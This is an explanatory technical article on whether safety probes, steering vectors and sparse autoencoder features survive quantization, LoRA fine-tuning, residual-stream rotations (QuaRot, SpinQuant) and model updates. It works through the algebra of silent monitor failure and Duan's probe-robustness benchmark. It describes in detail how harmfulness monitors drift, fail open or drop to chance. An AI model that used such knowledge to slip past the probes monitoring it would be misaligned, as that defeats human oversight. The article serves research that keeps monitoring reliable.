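# Do probes, steering vectors and sparse features survive quantization, fine-tuning and new model versions?

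## What are probes, steering vectors and sparse features, and what ties them to one model?

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features are tools for reading or changing a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe predicts a property of the text from an activation, such as whether a user's request is harmful. A steering vector shifts activations while the model is generating text, to change the model's behavior. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few components, called features, many of which people can name.

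Researchers make each of these tools from the activations of one checkpoint, meaning one fixed set of a model's weights. The tool often stays the same when an operator compresses the model to serve it more cheaply, a customer fine-tunes it, or the developer ships a new version. It usually still runs, taking in a vector of the right length and putting out a normal-looking number, but the number may no longer mean what it meant when someone validated the tool. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fine-tuning often makes probes fail silently in this way.

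### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones but does no processing itself. Most probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders read from it or write to it. Its width depends on the model. It has 2,304 numbers per token in Gemma-2-2B, 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, three models used in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026).

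The tools assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. For example, activations on harmful requests would lie further along some direction than activations on harmless ones. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) call this the linear representation hypothesis in *From Weights to Activations*. They rely only on a weak form of it, in which the linear structure is approximate but stable enough to use.

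The architecture doesn't determine where such a direction points. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get a model with exactly the same behavior. The harmful-request direction would then consist of different numbers. In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates carry special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, a common training algorithm. Even so, a stored direction has meaning only alongside the weights that produced it.

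### Probes

A linear probe holds one weight per coordinate, in a vector w, and a constant b. Its score for an activation h is

s = w·h + b

where w·h multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher runs labelled prompts through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and fits w and b by logistic regression. That method turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. Duan's harmfulness probes use at most 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful where possible, with 70% for training and the rest for testing. On Gemma-2-2B, one such probe comes to 2,305 numbers. It costs almost nothing to run, because the model has already computed h.

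The system flags the prompt when the score s reaches a threshold T. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) treat T as part of the stored tool. Their deployer sets T once, so that the probe flags 1% of benign prompts, and doesn't change it afterward.

A probe can use one token or many. Duan's probe used only the last token of the prompt. The simplest probe tested in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages w·h over all tokens. The paper's more elaborate probes first pass the activations through a small neural network and give some tokens more weight than others.

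### Steering vectors

The commonest recipe for a steering vector is a difference of means. Take the average activation over harmful requests, subtract the average over harmless ones, and call the result v. During generation, replace each activation h at the chosen layer by

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. With a positive α, later layers receive activations that resemble those of a harmful request. If the direction works as hoped, a model with safety training becomes more inclined to refuse; a negative α pushes the other way.

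The choice of α matters about as much as the choice of v. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for these methods on Gemma-2 models, scaled its vectors to length one, tried several strengths on half of the test instructions, and measured the best one on the other half. A language model gave each output three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero. The strength chosen this way is a fitted number, much like a probe's threshold.

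The same vector can serve as a probe or a steering vector. Wu and colleagues used the difference-of-means vector v to detect a concept, scoring each activation h by v·h, and steered the model by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector, αw, to its activations. They also found that prompting steered better than any vector they tried, so a steering vector that works poorly after an update may not have worked especially well before it.

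### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to choose the concept before building a probe or a steering vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without one. It is a small network with two parts, an encoder and a decoder, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write in essentially this form:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list f, in which nearly all entries are zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the number of nonzero entries. Each entry, with its direction and its value, is a feature, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, the residual-stream dictionaries have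 between about 16,000 and a million features, with a target of 10 to 150 active at once.

In those SAEs, σ is a JumpReLU, which keeps a feature's value if it exceeds that feature's threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. A feature that fires on harmful requests therefore amounts to a linear probe with a built-in threshold, but trained without labels. People work out afterwards what the feature stands for, usually by having a language model describe the texts on which it fires. To steer with the feature, one adds a multiple of its decoder direction to h, as with v.

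An SAE is far bigger than a probe. The encoder weights alone take about 0.9 GB for a dictionary of 131,072 features on Gemma-2-9B. This size makes it tempting to keep using an old SAE.

### What a stored tool depends on

On disk, a probe, vector or dictionary is a few arrays of numbers. Whether the arrays work depends on conditions that the arrays themselves do not record:

- The weights have to be the ones the tool came from. Duan describes activation monitors as "tied to the representation geometry of a specific checkpoint". The Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* repository accordingly holds tools for one checkpoint only, the instruction-tuned 4B model. (Its model card nonetheless describes one folder as trained on the pretrained 270M model, evidently a sentence left over from another card.)
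- The layer has to match, and people count layers differently. In the Gemma-2 experiments of *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, the output of block ℓ sits at position ℓ + 1 in the software's list of hidden states. Anyone who takes position 20 for the output of block 20 gets a vector of the right length from the wrong place.
- So does the read-out site within the layer. McDougall and colleagues train separate SAEs on the attention output, on the output of the feed-forward part (the MLP) and on the residual stream after it.
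- Token position counts too. A probe fitted on the last token of a prompt has no claim to work on the first one, or on an average.
- The chat template, the fixed text and markers that wrap a user's message, decides what that last token is. Shire and Kim gave their models raw text in the first phase of their experiments and a different input format in the second. Partly for that reason they decline to credit the difference in failure counts between the phases to the kind of update.
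- Activations need the scale the tool expects. McDougall and colleagues note that raw activation sizes vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They normalize activations during training and afterwards fold the correction into the SAE's parameters, so users feed in raw activations. The Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B need their inputs scaled first. Subtracting the decoder's bias before encoding is another such convention, and *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) specifies that its Gemma SAE must not have it.
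- The number format of the computation affects the last digits of every activation. The two SAE studies just mentioned already differ here: one runs Gemma in bfloat16, the other mostly in FP16, a 16-bit format that spends more of its bits on precision and fewer on range.
- Finally there is the threshold, or for steering the strength, which someone tuned on the old model's activations.

A model update always changes the first of these, the weights, or at least the arithmetic done with them, and it can also change several of the others. For instance, a new chat version may come with new chat markers.

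### The ways a model changes

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4, plus some overhead for scale factors. INT8 and NF4 are common 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Weight-only methods such as GPTQ and AWQ round the weights and leave the activations in higher precision. Weight-and-activation methods, such as the 8-bit scheme W8A8, also round the activations that go into the matrix multiplications. Both kinds aim to keep the model's behavior the same while reducing the memory or compute it needs.

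Fine-tuning is further training, and its aim is a model that does something different. Full fine-tuning can move every weight. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product is added to it:

W′ = W + c·BA

where c is a fixed scaling factor. For a square matrix of width 3,584, W has about 12.8 million entries. With rank 16, the setting in Duan's experiments, B and A together have 114,688, or 0.9% as many. An operator can keep the adapter separate and apply it as the model runs, or add c·BA into W once and for all. The second option is merged LoRA, and apart from rounding it computes the same function as the first.

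QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a frozen base model already quantized to 4 bits, so the resulting model differs from the original in both its quantized weights and its added adapter. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) uses an adapter to recover accuracy that a model lost when its weights were quantized to 2 bits, rather than to learn a new task. It trains the adapter by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs.

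Distillation also produces successors, which are models trained from an earlier one. Developers often train a base model on the written-out reasoning of a stronger model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied these distilled successors alongside instruction-tuned ones, the chat versions that developers train from a base model.

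A new model generation usually means a new training run from random weights, sometimes with a different width, depth or vocabulary. If the width differs, the old probe no longer fits and the software reports an error. Smaller updates rarely trigger that warning. Shire and Kim compared seven settings in the configuration files of 18 pairs of public checkpoints from before and after an update. Eleven pairs were identical on all seven, and no pair differed in activation width or number of layers, so an old probe would load without an error on every updated model.

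### Measures

AUC, also written AUROC, is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Duan's harmfulness probes had a median AUC of 0.946 on the unmodified models. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, AUC converts into the distance d′ between the two averages, in standard deviations, by a formula that Tsatsos uses:

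d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 2.3.

However, a guardrail must raise few false alarms when most of its traffic is benign. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positives caught when the threshold is set to flag a given share of negatives. In the same bell-curve example, a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts catches only half of the harmful ones, and a threshold that flags 5% catches three quarters.

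AUC involves no threshold, so it can stay the same even when an update makes a frozen tool's old threshold unsuitable. Suppose an update raises every score in the example by one standard deviation. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.95. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate also stays at one half if the evaluator picks a new threshold from the new scores. But a deployer who kept the old threshold would now flag about 9% of benign prompts. If the update had lowered every score by the same amount, the probe would flag almost no benign prompts at the old threshold and catch about 16% of harmful ones. Shire and Kim say that a guardrail fails closed when its false-positive rate at the old threshold at least doubles, and fails open when that rate falls to half or less.

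Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance even though the two directions are still far from identical.

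Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each actual next token in a test text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. People who quantize models often check that perplexity has barely risen. Perplexity depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it gives no direct information about any direction inside the model.

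### Probes in deployed Gemini

In January 2026 Google DeepMind reported that user-facing versions of Gemini now use probes of this type to detect misuse, and that its own research had informed them. Kramár and colleagues describe that research, which concerned requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on activations from halfway through the model and chose each threshold using a weighted error that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using the probe or Flash alone.

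Much of their work concerns probes that fail when conditions change. The averaging linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. The probe they finally selected missed 9% in short prompts and 3% in very long ones. They also tested multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

All of these are changes in the input. Each test ran the probe on the same model that had supplied its training activations, so the results don't measure what happens when Gemini itself changes and the probe doesn't. Shire and Kim cite the deployment as a reason to study that case, but they state that replacing the model while keeping the probe frozen is their own assumption.

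## How can a change to the model break a stored direction?

Take one prompt and one layer. If the old model computes the activation h there, the updated model computes

h′ = h + δ

where δ is the change that the update caused. A frozen probe gives the new activation the score

s′ = w·(h + δ) + b = s + w·δ

The score changes by w·δ, so only the part of δ along w affects it. A small δ along w can make the probe useless, even though a much larger δ at right angles to w would leave its scores unchanged. The total distance that activations moved is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular probe still works.

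How δ varies from prompt to prompt also matters. The simplest patterns are random noise, a shift shared by all prompts, a rotation of the concept's direction, and a rescaling. A real update usually contains some of each.

### Effects on a probe

Suppose the scores of benign and harmful prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages 3 standard deviations apart. The AUC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.983. A threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average and catches about 75% of harmful prompts.

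Noise is a δ that is unrelated to the prompt's label. Rounding errors from quantization are a natural candidate, though they may depend on the prompt's content. Noise widens both bell curves. If its standard deviation along w is τ times that of the original curves, the separation falls from 3 to 3/√(1 + τ²).

In high dimensions, random noise must be large to make τ large. If δ points in a random direction, its component along w is typically 1/√d of its length, which is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. For τ to reach 0.5, δ would have to be about 32 standard deviations long. If activations within a class vary equally in all directions, a typical one lies 64 standard deviations from the class average, so the error would have to be half as large as the natural variation between prompts. This is the main theoretical reason to expect probes to tolerate rounding.

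In a common shift, δ is the same for every prompt. This leaves AUC unchanged but puts the old threshold in the wrong place. If the scores rise by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate goes from 1% to about 3.4%.

In a rotation, the difference between the two class averages keeps its length but turns by an angle θ away from w. (From here on, θ is this angle, not a JumpReLU threshold.) The probe measures only the part of the difference that lies along w, so the separation becomes 3·cos θ. At 30° that is 2.6, which lowers AUC to 0.967 and recall at 1% false positives to 61%. At 45°, AUC is still 0.933, but recall falls to 42%. Changing the threshold can't restore the lost separation, but training a new probe can, because the two classes are as far apart as before in the new direction. Duan found this pattern after fine-tuning, when probes retrained on the updated activations recovered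 most of the lost performance.

The cosine rule assumes that activations within each class vary equally in all directions, but real activations don't. Tsatsos found that the angle between the old and new directions poorly predicts whether a probe still works in real successor models.

Rescaling multiplies every activation by a constant c, so that δ = (c − 1)h. If c is positive, this leaves AUC unchanged too, because no strictly increasing transformation of a score can change AUC. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on statistical inference from proxy estimates, gives a short proof. At a fixed threshold, the change in the false positive rate depends on how far the scores lie from zero. With b = 0 and c = 1.1, false positives rise from 1% to 1.7% if the average benign score is zero. If the average is 10 standard deviations above zero, the same rescaling raises it by one standard deviation, and false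 positives rise from 1% to 11%.

| Change | AUC | Recall at a new 1% threshold | False positives at the old threshold | Recall at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 75% | 1.0% | 75% |
| Noise, τ = 0.5 | 0.971 | 64% | 1.9% | 73% |
| Shift of +0.5 standard deviations | 0.983 | 75% | 3.4% | 88% |
| Rotation by 30°, benign average fixed | 0.967 | 61% | 1.0% | 61% |
| Rescaling by 1.1, benign average at 0 | 0.983 | 75% | 1.7% | 81% |
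| Rescaling by 1.1, benign average at 10 | 0.983 | 75% | 11% | 96% |

The largest rise in false positives that Shire and Kim measured looks much like a shift. When they applied a probe trained on the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 to the chat version, false positives at the old threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC only fell from 0.917 to 0.911. In the bell-curve model, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would produce that rise and also take recall from 36% to 82%. Measured recall rose from 40% to 79%, so a test on harmful prompts alone would have suggested that the probe had improved.

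The opposite happened between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model. The false-positive rate fell to about 5% of its old value and recall fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC (0.978 to 0.973).

Shire and Kim also tested how much of such changes a shift and a stretch can explain. They took the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, and moved each old score x to

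μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀

They then counted how many of these moved scores reached the old threshold. The result matched the actual change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, including 17 of the 22 where the rate had moved. The calculation had to include the change in spread as well as the shift. It uses scores from after the update, so it explains the change but doesn't forecast it. It also covers only benign prompts, so it can't show whether harmful prompts have moved closer to them.

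### Effects on steering vectors and sparse features

The effect of a steering vector depends on how later layers respond when αv is added to the stream, not on a score. Noise in h doesn't change v, and if the noise averages to zero, it should have little effect on the average result of steering. A common shift along v acts like steering that has already been applied. If the later layers are unchanged, the old α now overshoots or undershoots. After fine-tuning, the later layers may have adapted to the shift, in which case the old α could still be about right.

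If a change to the model rotates a concept's direction, the old steering vector pushes less along that direction and also pushes perpendicular to it. For a rotation of θ and a steering strength of α, the intended push is α·cos θ and the unintended push is α·sin θ. At 30° these are 87% and 50% of α. Multiplying the strength by 1/cos θ restores the intended push to the original α, but increases the unintended push to α·tan θ, which at 60° is 1.7 times the intended push. A strength sweep on the updated model may therefore find no good setting, because the text becomes incoherent before the concept is strong enough.

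Normalization layers determine how rescaling affects steering. Most current open models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size before each block processes it. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that multiplying RMSNorm's input by a constant doesn't change its output. Adding αv to a stream that is c times larger therefore has the same effect on the next block as adding (α/c)v to the original stream. If the stream grows by 25%, the steering effect is the same as if α were 20% smaller.

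An SAE feature is more brittle than a probe, because its value drops to exactly zero below its threshold. Suppose a feature has zero encoder bias and usually fires at a value 10% above its threshold. A 30° rotation multiplies that value by 0.87, which puts it 5% below the threshold, so the feature stops firing on those tokens. Scaling the activations down by 10% also stops it from firing, but would not change a probe's ranking of examples. After a rotation, the decoder also still writes the old direction, so even a feature that fires reconstructs only part of the concept, and the rest ends up in other features or in the reconstruction error.

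Rare features are also more sensitive to noise and shifts than a probe with a 1% threshold. A feature whose threshold lies 4 standard deviations above its background level fires by chance on about 3 tokens in 100,000. A shift of half a standard deviation raises that to 23, a factor of 7, compared with 3.4 for the probe. Noise with τ = 0.5 raises it from 3 to 17. If all 131,072 features in a dictionary were like this, the shift would raise the number of accidental firings per token from about 4 to about 30. That would be a noticeable share of the active features, since SAEs typically have tens active at once.

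### Changing coordinates without changing outputs

A model's activations can also change completely while its behavior stays exactly the same. Elhage and colleagues remarked that one can rotate the whole residual stream without affecting the model's behavior, and several compression methods have since built on this. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states it as a theorem for transformers with RMSNorm.

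Let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that RᵀR is the identity. Such a matrix rotates vectors (and possibly reflects them) without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Now change the weights as follows:

- Replace each token's embedding e by Re.
- Replace every matrix W_out that writes to the residual stream by R·W_out, and every bias added there by R times that bias.
- Replace every matrix W_in that reads from the stream by W_in·Rᵀ, including the last one, which computes the scores of the possible next tokens.

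The stream now starts as Re instead of e. RMSNorm divides by a vector's size, which R doesn't change, so the normalized vector is Rh, where h is the old normalized vector. The next matrix computes W_in·Rᵀ·R·h, which equals W_in·h. The rest of the attention or feed-forward block therefore gets the same input as before, whatever nonlinear operations it contains. The block's output is multiplied by R before it is added to the stream, and the sum of two rotated vectors is the rotated sum, so the stream remains the old one times R. The same holds for every layer up to the last matrix, which cancels R. Apart from rounding, the two models give identical outputs on every prompt.

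The normalization layers must be adjusted before the rotation, because RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and this doesn't commute with a rotation. For example, doubling the first coordinate and then turning the vector by 90° gives a different result from turning it first. One multiplies the gains into the matrices applied to the normalized vector, then sets the gains themselves to 1. This leaves the residual stream unchanged but changes the vector between the normalization and the next matrix.

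LayerNorm, the older alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation would break LayerNorm. In SliceGPT, Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm and makes the stream's coordinates always average zero. That change alone can alter the scores of a probe whose weights don't add up to zero, even without a rotation.

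A frozen tool has to move with the model. If h′ = Rh, then

(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

so a probe's weight vector w must become Rw, with b and the threshold as before. A steering vector v becomes Rv. In an SAE, the encoder W_enc becomes W_enc·Rᵀ, the decoder W_dec becomes R·W_dec, its bias b_dec becomes R·b_dec, and the feature values stay the same. With these changes every tool works exactly as it did.

Without them, the probe, steering vector and SAE almost completely stop working. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and a randomly rotated copy of it is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. In the bell-curve example, a cosine of that size reduces the separation from 3 standard deviations to 0.05 and the AUC from 0.983 to about 0.51. The steering vector pushes in an effectively random direction, and the SAE decomposes each activation into features unrelated to its content. Yet perplexity, benchmark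 scores and the generated text are the same as before.

### Quantizers that rotate the residual stream

People rotate models in practice because it makes them easier to quantize. In a trained transformer, a few coordinates of the activations have very large values. A quantizer with evenly spaced levels has to stretch them to cover those outliers, which leaves few levels for everything else. A rotation mixes the coordinates and spreads the outliers across all of them. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured this on LLaMA-2 7B using kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when there are more extreme values. Kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers before a random rotation and was about 3 in every layer afterwards.

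*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the residual stream by a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and signs that random choices determine. A typical stored direction overlaps with its rotated version as little as it would after a fully random rotation. *QuaRot* multiplies the RMSNorm gains into the next weights, then merges the rotation into the weights, and finally quantizes them.

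With simple rounding to 8 bits, QuaRot took the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B from 5.47 to 5.50 and its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 69.8% to 69.7%, which is nearly lossless by the usual standards. According to the algebra above, it would also reduce an unconverted residual-stream probe to chance accuracy. QuaRot's evaluation covers only perplexity, accuracy and speed, so this is a deduction rather than an experimental result, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong.

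SpinQuant learns its rotation R by starting from a random Hadamard matrix and adjusting it for 100 steps to reduce the quantized model's loss. Liu and colleagues chose to learn the rotation because, when they tried 100 random ones on a 4-bit LLaMA-2 7B, the best gave 13 points more accuracy than the worst. A stored direction converted for one quantized copy will not fit another copy made from a different starting matrix. Anyone who has the quantized model but not R would have to estimate R, for instance by comparing activations from the original and quantized models on the same prompts.

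Both methods use several other rotations that don't reach the residual stream. SpinQuant numbers its rotations R1 to R4, and QuaRot has close counterparts to all of them:

| Rotation | Where it acts | Merged offline or done at run time | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (Q in QuaRot) | Residual stream | Offline, in all matrices that read or write the stream | Rotated |
| R2 | Value vectors within each attention head | Offline, in the value and output matrices | Same coordinates |
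| R3 | Queries and keys | At run time; cancels when attention multiplies them | Same coordinates |
| R4 | Hidden activations of the feed-forward block | At run time, with the inverse offline in the next matrix | Same coordinates |
| QuIP-style | Inputs or outputs of single linear layers | At least partly at run time; cancels within the layer | Same coordinates |

R3 has to run during inference because the model applies its position encoding to queries and keys after computing them, which prevents merging R3 into the weights. QuaRot also runs a rotation across attention heads and merges the inverse into the output matrix. A tool that reads keys, attention-head outputs or hidden feed-forward activations can therefore break even when every residual-stream tool still works.

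The last row of the table describes an option in LLM Compressor, a quantization library from the project behind the inference engine vLLM. According to Red Hat's (2025) notes on version 0.7.0, the QuIP-style option rotates a layer's output back to the original space, while R1 and R2 are permanently merged into the weights. The QuIP-style option now rotates only layer inputs by default, according to vLLM's *Applying Transforms to Improve Quantization Accuracy*. The stream keeps its old coordinates under both versions of the QuIP-style option.

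The name of a quantization method doesn't show whether the residual stream has been rotated. A recipe in vLLM's *Attention Quantization in LLM Compressor* uses the SpinQuant option with R3 alone, which leaves the stream unrotated. A model labeled GPTQ may have a rotated stream, since QuaRot and SpinQuant both apply GPTQ after rotating. LLM Compressor records the rotations under `transform_config` in the model's configuration file. For other models, comparing a few activations with those of the original would quickly show whether the stream has been rotated.

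R1 cannot be applied in this form to every model. QuaRot assumes that each block normalizes only its input. Gemma-2 also normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and there is no matrix between that normalization and the addition to absorb the gain.

### SmoothQuant and AWQ

SmoothQuant and AWQ deal with outliers by rescaling single coordinates, or channels, instead of mixing them. Both rely on the fact that the product Wx of a layer's weight matrix and its input stays the same if you divide each coordinate xⱼ by a number sⱼ and multiply the matching column of W by sⱼ.

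Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, quantize both weights and activations to 8 bits. They found that outliers are about 100 times larger than most activation values and stay in the same channels from token to token. Their usual setting splits the difficulty evenly between activations and weights:

sⱼ = √(max|xⱼ| / max|Wⱼ|)

Here Wⱼ is the column of W that multiplies xⱼ. If a channel's activations are 100 times larger than another's and the weights are similar, its sⱼ is 10 times larger.

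*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) scales up the weight columns that multiply large activations, because rounding error is smaller relative to a larger weight if the spacing between quantization levels stays the same. On OPT-6.7B at 3 bits, doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels reduced perplexity from 23.5 to 11.9, compared with 10.9 for the unquantized model.

The division by sⱼ has to happen before the layer. Doing it at run time would slow the model down, so both methods usually merge it into the preceding operation. For the inputs to attention and feed-forward blocks, this is the normalization layer, whose gain absorbs the factor 1/sⱼ. This rescales the vector after the normalization but leaves the residual stream before it at its old scale. Xiao and colleagues mention an exception. When a layer's input comes directly from adding a block's output to the stream,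 an extra scaling can be put on the residual branch.

The standard AWQ settings for Llama models, which vLLM documents, rescale the normalized inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks, the value vectors on their way to the attention output matrix, and the hidden activations of the feed-forward block. The outputs that the blocks add to the residual stream keep their scale. A probe on the residual stream after layer 20 is therefore affected only by rounding errors, while a probe on the normalized input to layer 21 may lose most of the contribution from the channels it relied on. An SAE trained on attention-head outputs before the output matrix can also stop matching the activations, while one trained after that matrix still fits.

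Channel scaling requires opposite corrections for probes and steering vectors. When xⱼ becomes xⱼ/sⱼ, a probe's weight wⱼ must become wⱼ·sⱼ to give the same score, but a steering vector's entry vⱼ must become vⱼ/sⱼ because it is added to the rescaled activations. Someone who uses one stored vector for both purposes therefore needs two versions of it after the update. For a rotation, the two corrections are identical.

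Duan tested probes under INT8, NF4, GPTQ, AWQ and a SmoothQuant-style W8A8 quantization, using only activations from the residual stream. None of these methods rotates the stream by itself, so the experiments tested how well probes withstand rounding errors. They did not test probes under QuaRot or SpinQuant, which rotate it.

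## Do frozen probes survive quantization and light fine-tuning?

Frozen probes usually survive quantization, as long as the quantizer doesn't rotate the residual stream. They often fail after fine-tuning, even when it is very light. Most of the evidence comes from a benchmark in Duan's *Do Safety Monitors Stay Reliable After an Update?* (2026), a later version of *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*.

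### Duan's benchmark

Duan took two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained linear probes to detect four properties of a prompt:

- Harmfulness, with labels from the WildGuardMix dataset.
- Privacy, meaning whether the text contains personal information.
- Refusal-compliance, meaning whether a prompt from the XSTest dataset is really unsafe or only sounds unsafe. Despite the name, the labels describe the prompt and not whether the model refused.
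- High stakes, with synthetic prompts that cover the same topics in a low-stakes and a high-stakes version.

The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. For each model, property and layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different 85% of the training prompts.

Duan then froze the probes and applied them to twelve updated versions of the models. Five were quantized (INT8, NF4, GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8). Six came from three LoRA adapters, each tested both as a separate run-time adapter and merged into the weights. One adapter learned general instruction following, another safe refusals, and the third how to rewrite text to leave out personal information. The twelfth update was a QLoRA safety adapter on an NF4 base. The safety and privacy training data didn't overlap with the data for the corresponding probes.

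The full grid has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, where a cell is one probe on one updated model. Public GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 checkpoints existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cells.

Duan set three criteria before the full run. A cell counted only if the probe's AUC was at least 0.75 before the update, and all 2,520 cells passed. A drop in AUC of 0.05 or more was classed as large. An AUC below 0.70 after the update was classed as an operational failure, meaning the probe was no longer usable.

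### Results by type of update

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA at run time | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Large drops occurred in 16 of the 840 quantization cells (1.9%) and in 752 of the 1,680 fine-tuning cells (45%). The contrast held at any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, with large drops in fewer than 7% of quantization cells and more than 35% of cells in every LoRA family. Quantization had little effect at any depth, while fine-tuning damaged probes at most layers, and QLoRA did the most damage around the middle layers.

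Duan suggests that quantization is harmless because its designers try to preserve the model's outputs, and the remaining errors are small and roughly equal in all directions. This fits the earlier calculation for random noise. Fine-tuning is not constrained to preserve the outputs, so it can rotate the direction that a probe reads.

Duan also suggests that any compression that preserves a model's function may leave probes intact. This seems too broad, since QuaRot and SpinQuant also preserve outputs well, but they rotate the residual stream, so a probe that isn't rotated to match should perform at chance. The benchmark's good results apply only to quantizers that keep the residual stream's coordinates.

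### Which probes broke

| Probe | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Median change in recall at 5% false positives | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 | 35.9% |
| High stakes | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 | 7.9% |

Each row pools 630 cells. A third of them are quantization cells, which had almost no large drops, so the last column understates the damage from fine-tuning. Privacy probes had 360 large drops. Quantization produced only 16 in total, so at least 344 of the 360 came from the 420 fine-tuning cells, a rate of at least 82%. The same reasoning gives 8% to 12% for refusal-compliance.

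Privacy probes also account for most of the operational failures, at least 129 of 231. Harmfulness and high-stakes probes together had about 52. Refusal-compliance probes had at most 50, because a cell can fail only if it also has a large drop, and only 50 of their cells did.

Duan offers two possible reasons why privacy probes are so fragile. The first is that some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the model handles personal information. The privacy adapter did damage these probes most, but it accounts for only 120 of the 420 fine-tuning cells. Even if all 120 had a large drop, so did at least 224 of the other 300, where the fine-tuning was on general instructions or refusals. The second is that personal information is a narrow detail of the text, which the model may store in low-variance directions that training easily disturbs. This explanation seems more promising, but the benchmark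 doesn't test it.

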